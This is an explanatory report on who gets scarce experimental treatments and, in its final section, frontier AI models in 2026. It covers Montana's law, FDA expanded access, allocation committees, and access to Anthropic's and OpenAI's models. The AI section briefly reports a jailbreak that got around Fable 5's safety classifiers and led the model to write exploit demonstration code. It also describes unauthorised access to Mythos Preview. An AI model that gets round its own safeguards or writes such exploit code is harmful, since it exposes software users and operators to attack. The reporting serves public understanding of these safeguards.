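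An experimental drug should reach a Montana patient in the following way:

1. The developer completes Phase I and applies to a review board, which approves or rejects the treatment plan.
2. A centre obtains a state licence, signs a transfer agreement with a local hospital and appoints or hires a review board. It may get a provisional licence without a board but cannot treat anyone until it has one.
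3. The patient's own doctor, or another qualified practitioner, examines the patient and recommends the treatment.
4. The patient gives consent and signs an agreement that states the cost and reproduces the law on immunity from lawsuits.
5. The centre treats the patient. It must tell the state within five days if the patient dies, goes into hospital or suffers other serious harm, and it must give the board its data on harms.
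6. At least once a year the board publishes how many treatments it reviewed and approved, what harm patients suffered and how they fared.

The reporting duty is stricter than anything the stem cell clinics faced when they relied on the surgical exception, and the reports could show whether a treatment is injuring people. The duty's weakness is that the medical director, who works for the centre, decides which events are serious.

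The reports will be less useful for judging whether treatments work. Commenters asked the department to require centres to decide in advance how they would measure success, monitor patients afterwards in proportion to the risk, and separate side effects from the course of the disease. The department declined each request, usually saying that centres are not running clinical trials. A centre could therefore publish an average improvement among patients who chose to pay, with no comparison group and no standard follow-up, which is much the same weakness that Minicircle's study had.

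The department also refused to require a cooling-off period before consent, a plain-language explanation of the immunity law, or special standards for advertising. It said patients could ask questions and marketing was outside the scope of the rules.

### Who runs the review board

The review board does most of the oversight in this system. It must document that a treatment meets the safety standards of recognised regulators, that patients can understand the consent process, that the risks are reasonable, and that someone has properly assessed the alternatives. Its members must include a Montana-licensed physician, a researcher who knows clinical outcome data, and an ethicist. The state licenses the centre but does not appoint the board.

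Infinita, Anzinger's group of companies, set up the first board within days of the rules taking effect. Montana Governance Services Inc. runs the board, and Anzinger told MIT Technology Review that this company is "under the Infinita umbrella". The board's website at first gave the impression that the board was a state body, but after Senator Bogner objected, the website began describing it as a private service.

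The five members have serious credentials, and three of them come from longevity research, the field whose advocates promoted the law. Matt Kaeberlein studies ageing and has publicly criticised the sale of unproven peptides and stem cells. Felipe Sierra used to direct research on the biology of ageing at the National Institute on Aging, and Jamie Justice runs a $101 million prize competition for treatments that counter the effects of age. James Burke is an oncologist in Montana. The ethicist, Jessica Flanigan, wrote *Pharmaceutical Freedom* and has long defended people's right to medicate themselves.

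Developers pay $12,500 for each review, and Infinita uses the fees to pay board members a flat amount. This is sensible, since members earn no more for approving an application than for refusing it. Anzinger says that the members and their decisions will be independent of Infinita. But Infinita collects more in fees when more developers apply, and a board with a reputation for refusing would probably attract fewer applications. Other groups may set up boards too, and a centre can choose among them. Competition could lower the price or speed up reviews, but it could also reward the most lenient board.

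The rule on conflicts of interest bars members who have any personal, financial, employment or ownership interest in the centre that the board serves, but it does not mention the companies whose drugs the board reviews, or whoever owns the board. A member with shares in a drug's developer would not break that rule unless the developer also had a stake in the centre. Under a separate clause, members are to follow professional standards on disclosing and managing financial conflicts, which probably covers such shares but leaves the details to the members. Justice has voluntarily promised to step aside from any decision involving competitors in her prize or others affiliated with it, which is good practice.

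Infinita also includes an investment company. There is no evidence that it owns part of any applicant, but the rules would not require it to disclose a stake. A stronger rule would extend the ban to developers and the board's owner, and have the state assign each application to a board. The department told commenters that an ordinary professional fee would not disqualify a board member.

Many American drug trials get their ethical clearance from commercial review boards that charge the sponsor, but the FDA also reviews the application and can put the trial on hold. Montana doesn't require anyone to check the board's judgment before the first patient pays. Texas had relied on review boards in much the same way.

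By the end of July, two developers had applied, one with a drug for nerve pain and the other with one for hearing loss. The nerve pain drug had been approved by September 8, according to MATR. The FDA takes less time to review an application for a first human trial, so six weeks is not suspiciously fast. One approval is too few to show whether the board is strict, but its first annual report should be more useful, because readers can then compare the number of treatments reviewed with the number approved.

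### Two per cent for other patients

Centres can charge any price, so access will depend heavily on money. To address this, the legislature created a "health freedom and access requirement", under which each centre must spend 2% of its net annual profits on Montana residents who qualify. A centre can treat some of them free of charge or pay into a state account that helps people buy ordinary health insurance. The account is for people with incomes between 139% and 400% of the federal poverty level, so it includes some middle-class people and excludes the poorest.

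The sums are likely to be small. A centre with $1 million in profit would owe $20,000. The recent median price of new drugs for rare diseases is $218,872, according to MIT Technology Review. At that price, a centre would need almost $11 million in profit for its 2% to pay for one patient. A centre that chose the insurance account would not widen access to experimental treatment at all, because insurers do not have to cover it.

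The legislature did not define "net annual profits". Commenters asked the department to define the term and to say whether a centre that lost money would owe anything. The department replied that the rules did not use the term and that the second question was outside their scope. A centre that pays high fees to a parent company could report little profit and give little away. A charge on revenue, or a fixed share of free places, would be harder to avoid.

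### Oversight at home or treatment abroad

Supporters of the Montana system say that people who want experimental treatment will get it somewhere, so it is better for them to get it where there are inspectors. Dylan Livingston, who runs the Alliance for Longevity Initiatives, imagined himself as a millionaire choosing a gene therapy and said, "I’d rather be in Montana than Honduras," according to Gizmodo. He also wanted the money to stay in the United States. Kaeberlein calls the system a middle ground between medical tourism and a ban, with independent review, a physician in charge and data at the end.

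This is persuasive for a patient who would otherwise fly to Roatán. Montana offers a licensed doctor, a hospital that has agreed to take emergencies, and a requirement that deaths be reported to an official within five days. If something goes wrong a month later, the patient's own doctor can call the centre and ask for the records.

The argument is weaker for everyone else. It assumes that Montana will draw patients away from foreign clinics, but it may mostly attract people who would not have gone abroad. The first applications suggest this. Stanley Kim, whose company WinSanTor is developing a treatment for nerve pain, expects many of the about 15,000 patients who receive its newsletter to travel to Montana. Some are desperate, and Kim says he hears from patients who are suicidal. Few of the newsletter's readers would have gone to Honduras, so for them treatment in Montana should be compared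 with waiting for the trial results or joining a trial.

Critics add that most of the drugs will fail, as most drugs that enter trials do. Aaron Kesselheim, who studies drug regulation at Harvard Medical School, points out that seriously ill patients can already use expanded access, and says that no legitimate manufacturer should fear it. Under expanded access, companies may charge only enough to cover their costs, which they have to justify to the FDA. Kaeberlein sees the freedom to charge more as an advantage of Montana's law, because it gives companies a business reason to take part.

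Both men are partly right about price. A small company may be unable to supply a drug at cost to hundreds of patients, so allowing a profit could bring some treatments to people who would otherwise get nothing. But a company that can profit from a drug before finishing its trials has less reason to finish them. Kim says he will sell at cost and continue his trials, but Montana's law doesn't require other companies to do either.

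The hardest case for the critics is a patient whom expanded access cannot help. Ceres Brain Therapeutics, a French company, has a nasal spray for a rare genetic disorder that deprives the brain of energy. It has tested the spray on 48 healthy adults, but never on a child or on anyone with the disorder. The company has not registered the drug with the FDA and makes it in a way that does not meet the agency's standards, so it cannot use expanded access. The father of a three-year-old American boy with the disorder wants to buy the spray before his son's brain becomes less able to recover. Montana's law could in theory allow the sale, but he would be buying the drug without knowing whether it is safe for a small child.

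### The conflict with federal law

Ceres has not applied. Its chief executive, Thomas Joudinaud, likes Montana's system but fears that an accident there would damage the company's standing with the FDA, whose approval it would need to sell the drug nationwide.

He has reason to worry, because federal law generally forbids companies to ship unapproved drugs across state lines. There are exceptions for trials, expanded access and the federal right to try, which covers only some patients with life-threatening illnesses. A healthy customer who wants to age more slowly fits none of these. The law firm Goodwin (2026) says Montana may be testing whether a state can take over part of the FDA's traditional role.

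Infinita and others have asked the FDA to promise that companies will not suffer for taking part. According to MIT Technology Review, the agency only restated federal law, and it told the magazine that it does not comment on state legislation. Christopher Robertson, a health law specialist at Boston University, warns that even a promise might not outlast the current administration. The uncertainty probably deters the wrong companies, because developers that hope for FDA approval have much more to lose than those that never plan to seek it. WinSanTor is an exception, since it is still running ordinary trials.

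The FDA may be waiting for a centre to start treating patients before it acts, since Celltex was already treating patients when the agency sent it a warning letter. In July, supporters expected the first centre to open around the end of the year, but there were no reports by early December 2026 that one had opened. Montana has 90 days to decide on a complete application, so a delay of some months was likely anyway.

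## Compassionate use, right to try and committees that allocate scarce drugs

Seriously ill Americans could get unapproved drugs through expanded access long before Montana widened its right-to-try law. The FDA allows almost every request, so the manufacturer is more likely to be the one that refuses. It can choose among patients however it likes, which means fame and connections can affect who gets the drug. In 2015 Johnson & Johnson tried to limit that influence by having an outside committee judge requests without seeing patients' names.

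### Expanded access step by step

FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2026) sets out the process. For a single patient it works like this:

1. The doctor judges that the drug is probably no more dangerous to the patient than the disease. The patient must have a serious or life-threatening condition, no satisfactory alternative and no way to join a trial.
2. The doctor asks the company for the drug. The company may refuse, and the FDA cannot overrule it. A company that agrees can give the doctor a letter that lets the FDA consult its confidential file on the drug.
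3. The doctor sends the FDA a form that takes about 45 minutes to complete. Reviewers decide whether the possible benefit justifies the risk and whether supplying the patient would interfere with the drug's trials.
4. A review board considers the treatment. For one patient, the board's chair or another designated member can usually do this alone.
5. The patient gives informed consent, after learning that the drug is investigational and may be neither safe nor effective.
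6. The doctor treats the patient. The FDA must hear about any serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, and it receives a written summary of the results when treatment ends.

Treatment can start 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or earlier if the agency allows it. In an emergency, an FDA official can give permission by telephone. The doctor then has five working days to tell the review board and 15 to send the FDA the paperwork.

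The FDA's review can protect a patient even when the agency approves the request. The agency sometimes knows of risks that the doctor does not, because it holds confidential data from trials and from other patients' treatment. Before approving a request, the FDA can use those data to make a company change the treatment plan, according to Alison Bateman-House, an ethicist at New York University whom FactCheck.org interviewed for *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026).

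In fiscal year 2023, the latest with published counts, the FDA received 2,398 expanded access applications for drugs and biological products and allowed 2,362, or 98.5%, according to its *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*. Nearly all were for single patients. More than half of the 36 applications that did not go ahead were non-emergency requests for one patient to receive a biological product, a category that includes cell and gene therapies, but the FDA still allowed about 90% of these requests. The process can also handle a sudden rise in demand. In fiscal 2020, the first year of the Covid pandemic, emergency applications for single patients to receive biological products rose from 141 to 6,292, and the FDA allowed all but seven.

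These approval rates leave out patients whom a company has already refused, because an application rarely gets far without the company's consent. Nobody publishes a count of those refusals. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told FactCheck.org that companies were "more likely to say no than the FDA, by far".

Companies have several reasons to refuse requests for expanded access, according to Scientific American's *Fairer Way to Distribute Last-Ditch Drugs Gets Real-World Trial*. They may have too little of the drug to spare, and patients who can get it directly may not join a trial in which they could receive a placebo. Companies also fear that the death of a very sick patient will count against the drug. The FDA says it will not reject a drug solely because of a harmful event under expanded access, and knows of no case in which such an event prevented approval. It is more concerned about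 trials losing participants, especially for rare diseases, where a trial may need the few dozen patients who are treated outside it.

### The federal Right to Try Act

The Right to Try Act of 2018 lets a patient get an investigational drug without permission from the FDA or a review board. *Ethics framework for treatment use of investigational drugs* points out that treatment under the law needs no institutional oversight. The doctor must still support the treatment, the patient must consent in writing, and the company must agree to supply the drug.

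The Right to Try Act covers people with a life-threatening disease who have exhausted approved treatments and cannot take part in a trial. Expanded access also covers serious conditions that are unlikely to kill. Under the Act, the drug must have completed Phase I and still be in development. Companies report to the FDA once a year instead of after each patient.

Few companies have used right to try. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs from May 2018 to the end of 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. That makes 21, though a drug that patients received in two periods may be counted twice. The FDA has not published the number of patients. President Trump said in April and May 2026 that the law had saved thousands of lives, but the White House gave FactCheck.org no evidence for this. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, said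 there had been "a handful of reported cases". In a survey of 238 community oncologists, 46% had tried to use expanded access and 14% had tried to use right to try, so there may have been more attempts than the public reports suggest.

The right-to-try law removed a check that almost never stopped anyone, and it still lets companies refuse to provide a drug. Large drug companies also have little reason to bypass the FDA, since they will need its approval. Johnson & Johnson's policy requires FDA involvement even outside trials, on the grounds that only the agency may know about a safety problem.

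Some of the law's supporters now agree that it has achieved little directly. Jeffrey Singer of the libertarian Cato Institute, who backed the law in 2018, writes in *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can't They Use It?* that its record is "far thinner than the rhetoric". He told FactCheck.org that the campaign had still helped by making expanded access better known and pushing the FDA to simplify the application for it. The timing partly supports him, because the FDA introduced the short form in June 2016, two years before the federal law but while states were passing right-to-try laws.

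### ZMapp

Companies that agree to supply a scarce drug can decide who gets it. *An analysis of common ethical justifications for compassionate use programs* notes that most current legislation does not guarantee a consistent or fair choice. Some companies hold a lottery, while others decide case by case. According to Mullard, who interviewed the NYU ethicist Arthur Caplan in 2016, social media campaigns and personal connections can influence who is chosen.

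The Ebola epidemic of 2014 showed how hard it can be to tell whether that has happened. ZMapp, a mixture of three antibodies, existed in only a few doses and had been tested only in animals. Doctors first considered it for Sheik Umar Khan, Sierra Leone's leading Ebola doctor, who had caught the disease while treating others. According to an account from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, his team from Doctors Without Borders and the World Health Organization debated through the night. They feared that the drug might kill a national hero and destroy the public's remaining trust in the foreign medical effort. They also worried that he was too sick, according to NBC News. They decided against using it, and he died on July 29.

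The unused doses went to Liberia, where two American aid workers, Kent Brantly and Nancy Writebol, became the first people to receive ZMapp. Both recovered. People then asked, "Why Americans and not Africans?" (National Geographic, 2014). One ethicist defended the choice, arguing that the two had the training to understand the danger and had knowingly put themselves at risk to help others (Medical Xpress, 2014). The same was true of the many African health workers who died in the epidemic. Ezekiel Emanuel and Annette Rid wrote in *The Lancet* that "well-off and well-connected patients should not be further privileged" (Medical Xpress, *Ethical experts urge 'fair' sharing of Ebola test drugs as doctors cured*, 2014).

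No rule determined who should get the experimental Ebola drug first. Bioethics Today's *The Ethics of Ebola and Scarce and Experimental Drugs* identifies compassionate use as the ready justification for giving anyone a drug that had not even been through Phase I trials. But the FDA's criteria address whether an individual patient may receive a drug, and in any case, doctors in Liberia gave the first doses.

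Deliberate favouritism towards Americans is suspected but has not been shown. Khan's doctors had the drug first and chose not to use it, and his fame made them more cautious. Even if nobody meant to put Americans first, the aid workers probably benefited from having employers who could find out about an obscure American drug and get it to them. This advantage was worth less than it seemed at the time. In 2019, researchers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo stopped giving ZMapp in a trial because more patients survived on two other antibody treatments.

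### Josh Hardy

Josh Hardy was a seven-year-old American boy who had survived cancer but caught a virus that his weakened immune system could not fight. In early 2014 his doctors asked Chimerix, a small drug company, for brincidofovir, an antiviral it was still testing. Chimerix refused, as expanded access rules allowed, because it wanted to keep its money and staff for the trials that might get the drug approved.

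Josh's family appealed to the public. The story spread through social media and television, and Chimerix came under intense pressure. Within days it announced a new trial for about 20 patients, arranged with the FDA, and Josh was the first to be treated. He recovered from the infection but died in 2016 after further illness.

Publicity changed the outcome, so this case shows an unusual kind of favour, won through public sympathy rather than money or a friend at the company. The campaign also helped other patients, because the trial had places for them. But Chimerix had the same medical facts before the campaign and refused Josh the drug. A child with the same infection and a less appealing story might have died while the refusal stood.

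### President Trump's antibody treatment

On October 2, 2020, the day he announced that he had Covid, President Trump received an antibody mixture made by Regeneron that was still in trials. Regeneron said it had supplied a single dose after his doctors made a compassionate use request. The FDA had to give permission, so Trump got the drug through compassionate use rather than under the Right to Try Act, which he had signed two years earlier. Regeneron said that fewer than ten people had received the drug that way, while tens of thousands of Americans were testing positive every day.

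The request followed the rules, and Trump had a plausible medical case because he was 74 and overweight. Nobody has shown that Regeneron or the FDA passed over a particular patient to treat him. Still, few other men his age could have obtained the drug within a day of testing positive, and he knew Regeneron's chief executive. It is reasonable to suspect that his office helped him, but the public record does not prove it.

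The evidence of favour is stronger in the case of Ben Carson, Trump's housing secretary, who fell ill that November and wrote that Trump had "cleared" him for the same therapy. Expanded access has no step in which the president clears a patient. Carson may have been describing encouragement rather than a decision, but he evidently believed that Trump's help had mattered.

Trump called the drug a cure, though he had also taken other medicines. In November, the FDA authorised the drug for emergency use in high-risk patients, based on trial data.

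### The Johnson & Johnson committee

In 2015 Johnson & Johnson expected many requests for daratumumab, a promising drug for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, but had made little more than its trials needed. According to MacCracken, Kearns and Caplan, in *A Pioneering Industry-Academia Collaboration Celebrates 10 Years*, the Hardy case had drawn attention to how unclear companies' procedures were. The company asked Caplan, who had worked on rules for allocating donated organs, to help design a fairer procedure.

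The result was the Compassionate Use Advisory Committee, or CompAC. NYU chose the members and ran the committee, and the company paid for it. CompAC began with ten members from five countries, including doctors, ethicists and patient representatives. Caplan chaired it, unpaid and without a vote. About a quarter of the people NYU approached declined to serve because they might have to turn down dying patients.

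*A Pilot Experiment in Responding to Individual Patient Requests for Compassionate Use* (Caplan, Bateman-House and Waldstreicher, 2019) describes the process. A patient's doctor filled in a standard form on the website of Janssen, the company's drug division. Janssen's doctors removed requests that did not meet set criteria and passed the rest to the committee, which met online every week to discuss them. A doctor, an ethicist and a patient advocate from the committee then voted in private. They promised an answer within five working days, or one day in an emergency.

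The members did not see:

- the names of the patient and the doctor
- the patient's country
- the patient's gender, race or ethnicity
- the patient's income, occupation, marital status or insurance, which the form did not ask for

They did see the patient's age and medical history, and whether anyone depended solely on the patient for money or care. To prevent lobbying, NYU kept the members' names secret, except for Caplan's, and chose new voters each week.

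CompAC considered a lottery and a queue. BMJ's *A Novel Approach to Compassionate Use Allocation* (2018) explains that a lottery would have ignored how well the drug suited each patient, while a queue would have favoured patients whose doctors were better informed. The committee instead asked whether the drug was likely to harm the patient, whether there was evidence that it could help, and whether the patient was strong enough to benefit for a reasonable time. Over 80% of the patients it approved could still walk and look after themselves, with at most some limits on strenuous activity.

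If there was not enough of the drug for every suitable patient, the committee used tie-breakers. It could prefer a much younger patient (aged 43 rather than 85, for example, but not 54 rather than 56), someone with dependants, or someone who had taken part in a trial. It later added a tie-breaker for patients who had suffered from the disease for a long time without relief.

The preference for people with dependants is the most questionable of these. Members knew about the Seattle committee that chose patients for early kidney dialysis in the 1960s and caused outrage by judging their social worth. CompAC refused to consider jobs or criminal records, but a childless patient could still lose a tie for non-medical reasons. A lottery among equally suitable patients would have avoided that judgment. The committee needed tie-breakers only a few times.

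The pilot ran from July 2015 to January 2017.

| Stage | Requests |
|---|---|
| Considered by Janssen | 324 |
| Removed because the risk was too high or unknown | 62 |
| Removed because the patient had another treatment, trial or access programme to try | 56 |
| Removed for other reasons, such as missing information | 26 |
| Judged by the committee | 180 |
| Recommended for approval | 163 |
| Approved by Janssen | 165 |

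The figures come from Johnson & Johnson's *The Compassionate Use Advisory Committee*. Janssen accepted every positive recommendation. It also approved two patients whom the committee had first turned down, after their doctors sent further medical information that met the committee's guidelines.

The committee recommended granting 91% of the requests it judged, but Janssen had already removed 44% of the total without outside review. Most of Janssen's reasons were sensible, such as sending patients to a trial they could join. Still, anonymity protected only the patients whose forms reached the committee.

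The company also made the final decisions. Its chief medical officer, Amrit Ray, told The ASCO Post that the company would take full responsibility for each one and explain its choices to the committee. Critics asked whether Johnson & Johnson was handing off an unpleasant duty for the sake of appearances, and whether a university should lend its name to a drug company. These concerns were fair, since the company funded the committee. The terms of the deal partly addressed them by leaving members free to publish what they found, including the flaws.

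An outside firm later judged the pilot a success, and the company extended the model to other diseases. The committee now advises on the company's plans for access to each new drug, but Johnson & Johnson reviews most individual requests itself and asks the committee for help only with unusual ones. The outside members might therefore never see a request from a famous patient with an ordinary medical history.

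### What hiding a patient's identity can fix

Voters cannot favour a billionaire if they don't know the patient is one, and the billionaire's friends cannot easily lobby voters whose names they don't know. When CompAC looked at some of the hidden details after voting, it found no sign of unequal treatment by gender or nationality. The method deals with the kind of pressure Chimerix faced, because a television campaign does not change what voters read on an anonymous medical form.

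Anonymity works less well for a patient whom everyone can recognise. If committee members had received an urgent, anonymous request for Donald Trump, a 74-year-old man with Covid, on October 2, 2020, they would have guessed who he was. They could still have used written criteria to compare him with other patients, which would have given some protection, but only if those patients' doctors had also applied.

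Many doctors never apply. CompAC found that a small number of physicians had sent most of its requests and that 89% came from Europe, partly because American patients soon had other ways to get the drug. But the form was in English, treatment required repeated long infusions at a qualified hospital, and some doctors may not have known that they could ask. A patient who can afford a leading specialist is more likely to have a doctor who knows, so wealth can affect who applies even when it has no influence on the committee's vote.

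Hiding names also doesn't increase supply. If a company has 10 doses and 20 suitable patients, 10 will go without, however fairly the committee chooses. In some early weeks CompAC held back a dose in case a more promising patient applied the following week. The shortage of daratumumab ended within months because the FDA approved the drug in November 2015 and the company delayed or cancelled several other trials, which freed up more doses. We can therefore learn little from most of the committee's approvals about how it would have handled a lasting shortage. The company's group access programmes reached many more people, over 1,500 worldwide.

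Choosing patients fairly also does not make a drug safe. *Cost of Compassionate Use is Simply Too High*, published in Bioethics Today, called CompAC a "noble attempt" but objected that desperate patients were still hoping for a miracle from unproven drugs. Daratumumab was a favourable case because it was already in late trials and had shown good results. For a drug as untested as ZMapp in 2014, the committee would have had almost no evidence for judging risk or benefit.

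CompAC could have helped answer the safety question by recording what happened to its patients, and its members repeatedly asked for that information. But Janssen collected only reports of harm that doctors linked to the drug, which in some countries was all it could legally require. It could tell the committee how many of the patients' doctors had asked for more of the drug, but not what had happened to the patients.

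## Who was allowed to use the strongest AI models in 2026

When American AI developers began rationing their strongest models in 2026, they chose users by name, whereas Johnson & Johnson's committee had chosen patients by written criteria without knowing their names. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, picked the first users of Mythos Preview in April. From June, the US government also influenced who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The known users were companies, nonprofits and public bodies, and there is no public evidence that a wealthy individual was given access.

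### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, together with Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that such models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

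A criminal could use the same skill to break into a hospital or a power grid. Anthropic therefore had no plans to release Mythos Preview to the public and wanted better safeguards before it sold models of that class widely.

Anthropic named eleven outside partners in the announcement. Nine were technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), and the other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them there.

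Anthropic subsidised its partners' early access, whereas the stem cell clinics had charged for it. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so partners did not have to pay at first, and gave another $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, the model would cost $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text). In return, partners were to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

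JPMorgan was the only bank on the April list, but others soon followed. The Star's *Wall Street banks try out Anthropic’s Mythos as US urges testing* (2026) reported on April 13 that Trump administration officials were encouraging banks to use Mythos to look for weaknesses. Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup reportedly had access by April 24, according to Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026). Officials were promoting the model to particular firms seven weeks before the president signed an order on the subject.

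On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the code of any of these organisations could be catastrophic.

### Unauthorised users

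A few people outside the programme seem to have been using Mythos Preview from its first day. On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that they belonged to a private online forum. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that one of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed where Anthropic kept the model, using details of the company's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

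Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the source's account, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The source said the group had used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. There are no reports that anyone paid for access, so this was a leak rather than the kind of resale that supplies users in China.

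David Lindner, the head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Each of the 50 organisations may employ hundreds of people who can log in, and a developer that vets the organisation has not vetted those people. Lindner also said China must already have the model, but that was a guess.

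### The executive order of June 2

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The draft would have given the government access to a new model up to 90 days before anyone else outside the developer. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), and the signed order allows up to 30.

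The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to set up the following process within 60 days:

1. The government tests how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. The tests are classified, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
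2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to select those partners.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that nothing in this section authorises a compulsory licence for new models. It also includes the standard clause that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company left off a list could not sue under it. Another section requires the Department of Homeland Security to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

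The 60 days ran until August. In June the government therefore had no agreed procedure, yet it intervened in two releases that month.

### Fable 5 and the ban on foreign nationals

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier blocked a question about hacking, for example, an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered it instead.

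At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. It barred foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from both models, whether they were in the United States or abroad. American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of export controls of this kind. The executive order had not authorised a licence for AI models, but it left the Commerce Department's existing powers in place.

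According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, a "jailbreak", and that the government had learned of their report. The researchers' prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

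Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If those results are right, the directive removed very little danger, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government explained little publicly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

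### Who kept access and who lost it

After the shutdown, some early testers kept access to the older Mythos Preview, including the American companies Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was cut off. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, concludes that access depended on the export rule, not on merit. ENISA helps protect computer systems across the EU, so it was the kind of defender that Glasswing was meant to help.

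On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". More than 100 companies and institutions got access, according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026). *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Engadget, 2026) puts the number at around 100 and quotes Anthropic describing them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had belonged to Glasswing earlier that month, so the clearance covered a group roughly half that size.

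The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after almost three weeks. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Ordinary users abroad regained Fable 5 while foreign members of Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was working with the government to expand access to those members.

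### OpenAI's twenty partners

OpenAI had been showing the government its next model, GPT-5.6, for about a month when two White House offices asked the company to limit the release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

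The preview began on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that around 20 companies took part, and Quartz (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had told its employees to expect 20 partners. The figure is well supported for the first day, but only by news reports, because OpenAI publicly referred only to "a small group of trusted partners" (OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*) and did not name them. OpenAI expected to add more companies the following week.

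Accounts of the government's role differ:

- OpenAI's announcement said it had shared the partners' participation with the government.
- Chief executive Sam Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access one customer at a time.
- According to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, OpenAI described a process in which it shared names and the government gave feedback.
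- After the preview, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide on releases (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

The official was right about the executive order, which requires no permission. In practice, OpenAI was in a weak position to refuse, because two weeks earlier the government had forced its main rival to withdraw two models. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including defenders and partners abroad.

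OpenAI also thought the model was fit for wide release. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers. The model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. This put it below the "Critical" level for cyber risk in OpenAI's own framework. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, did further testing, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, OpenAI announced that the models would launch publicly on July 9, so the first partners had a 13-day lead.

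### How the lists were drawn up

| List | Who chose | Published criteria | What users had to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 7 | Anthropic | Builds or maintains critical software | Lessons, shared with other partners as far as possible |
| Glasswing expansion, June 2 | Anthropic, after working with the US government and others | An attack on its code could be catastrophic, and it meets Anthropic's security requirements | Nothing announced |
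| Mythos 5, June 26 | The Commerce Department gave approval | US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure | Nothing announced |
| GPT-5.6, June 26 | OpenAI shared names and the government responded | None | Nothing announced, though OpenAI wanted feedback |

None of these announcements offered excluded organisations a way to appeal. Anthropic's June criteria were the most informative because the company said that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This gives outsiders a specific claim to challenge. A regional hospital would struggle to qualify by that measure because it has far fewer patients, even though an attack on its computers could kill some of them.

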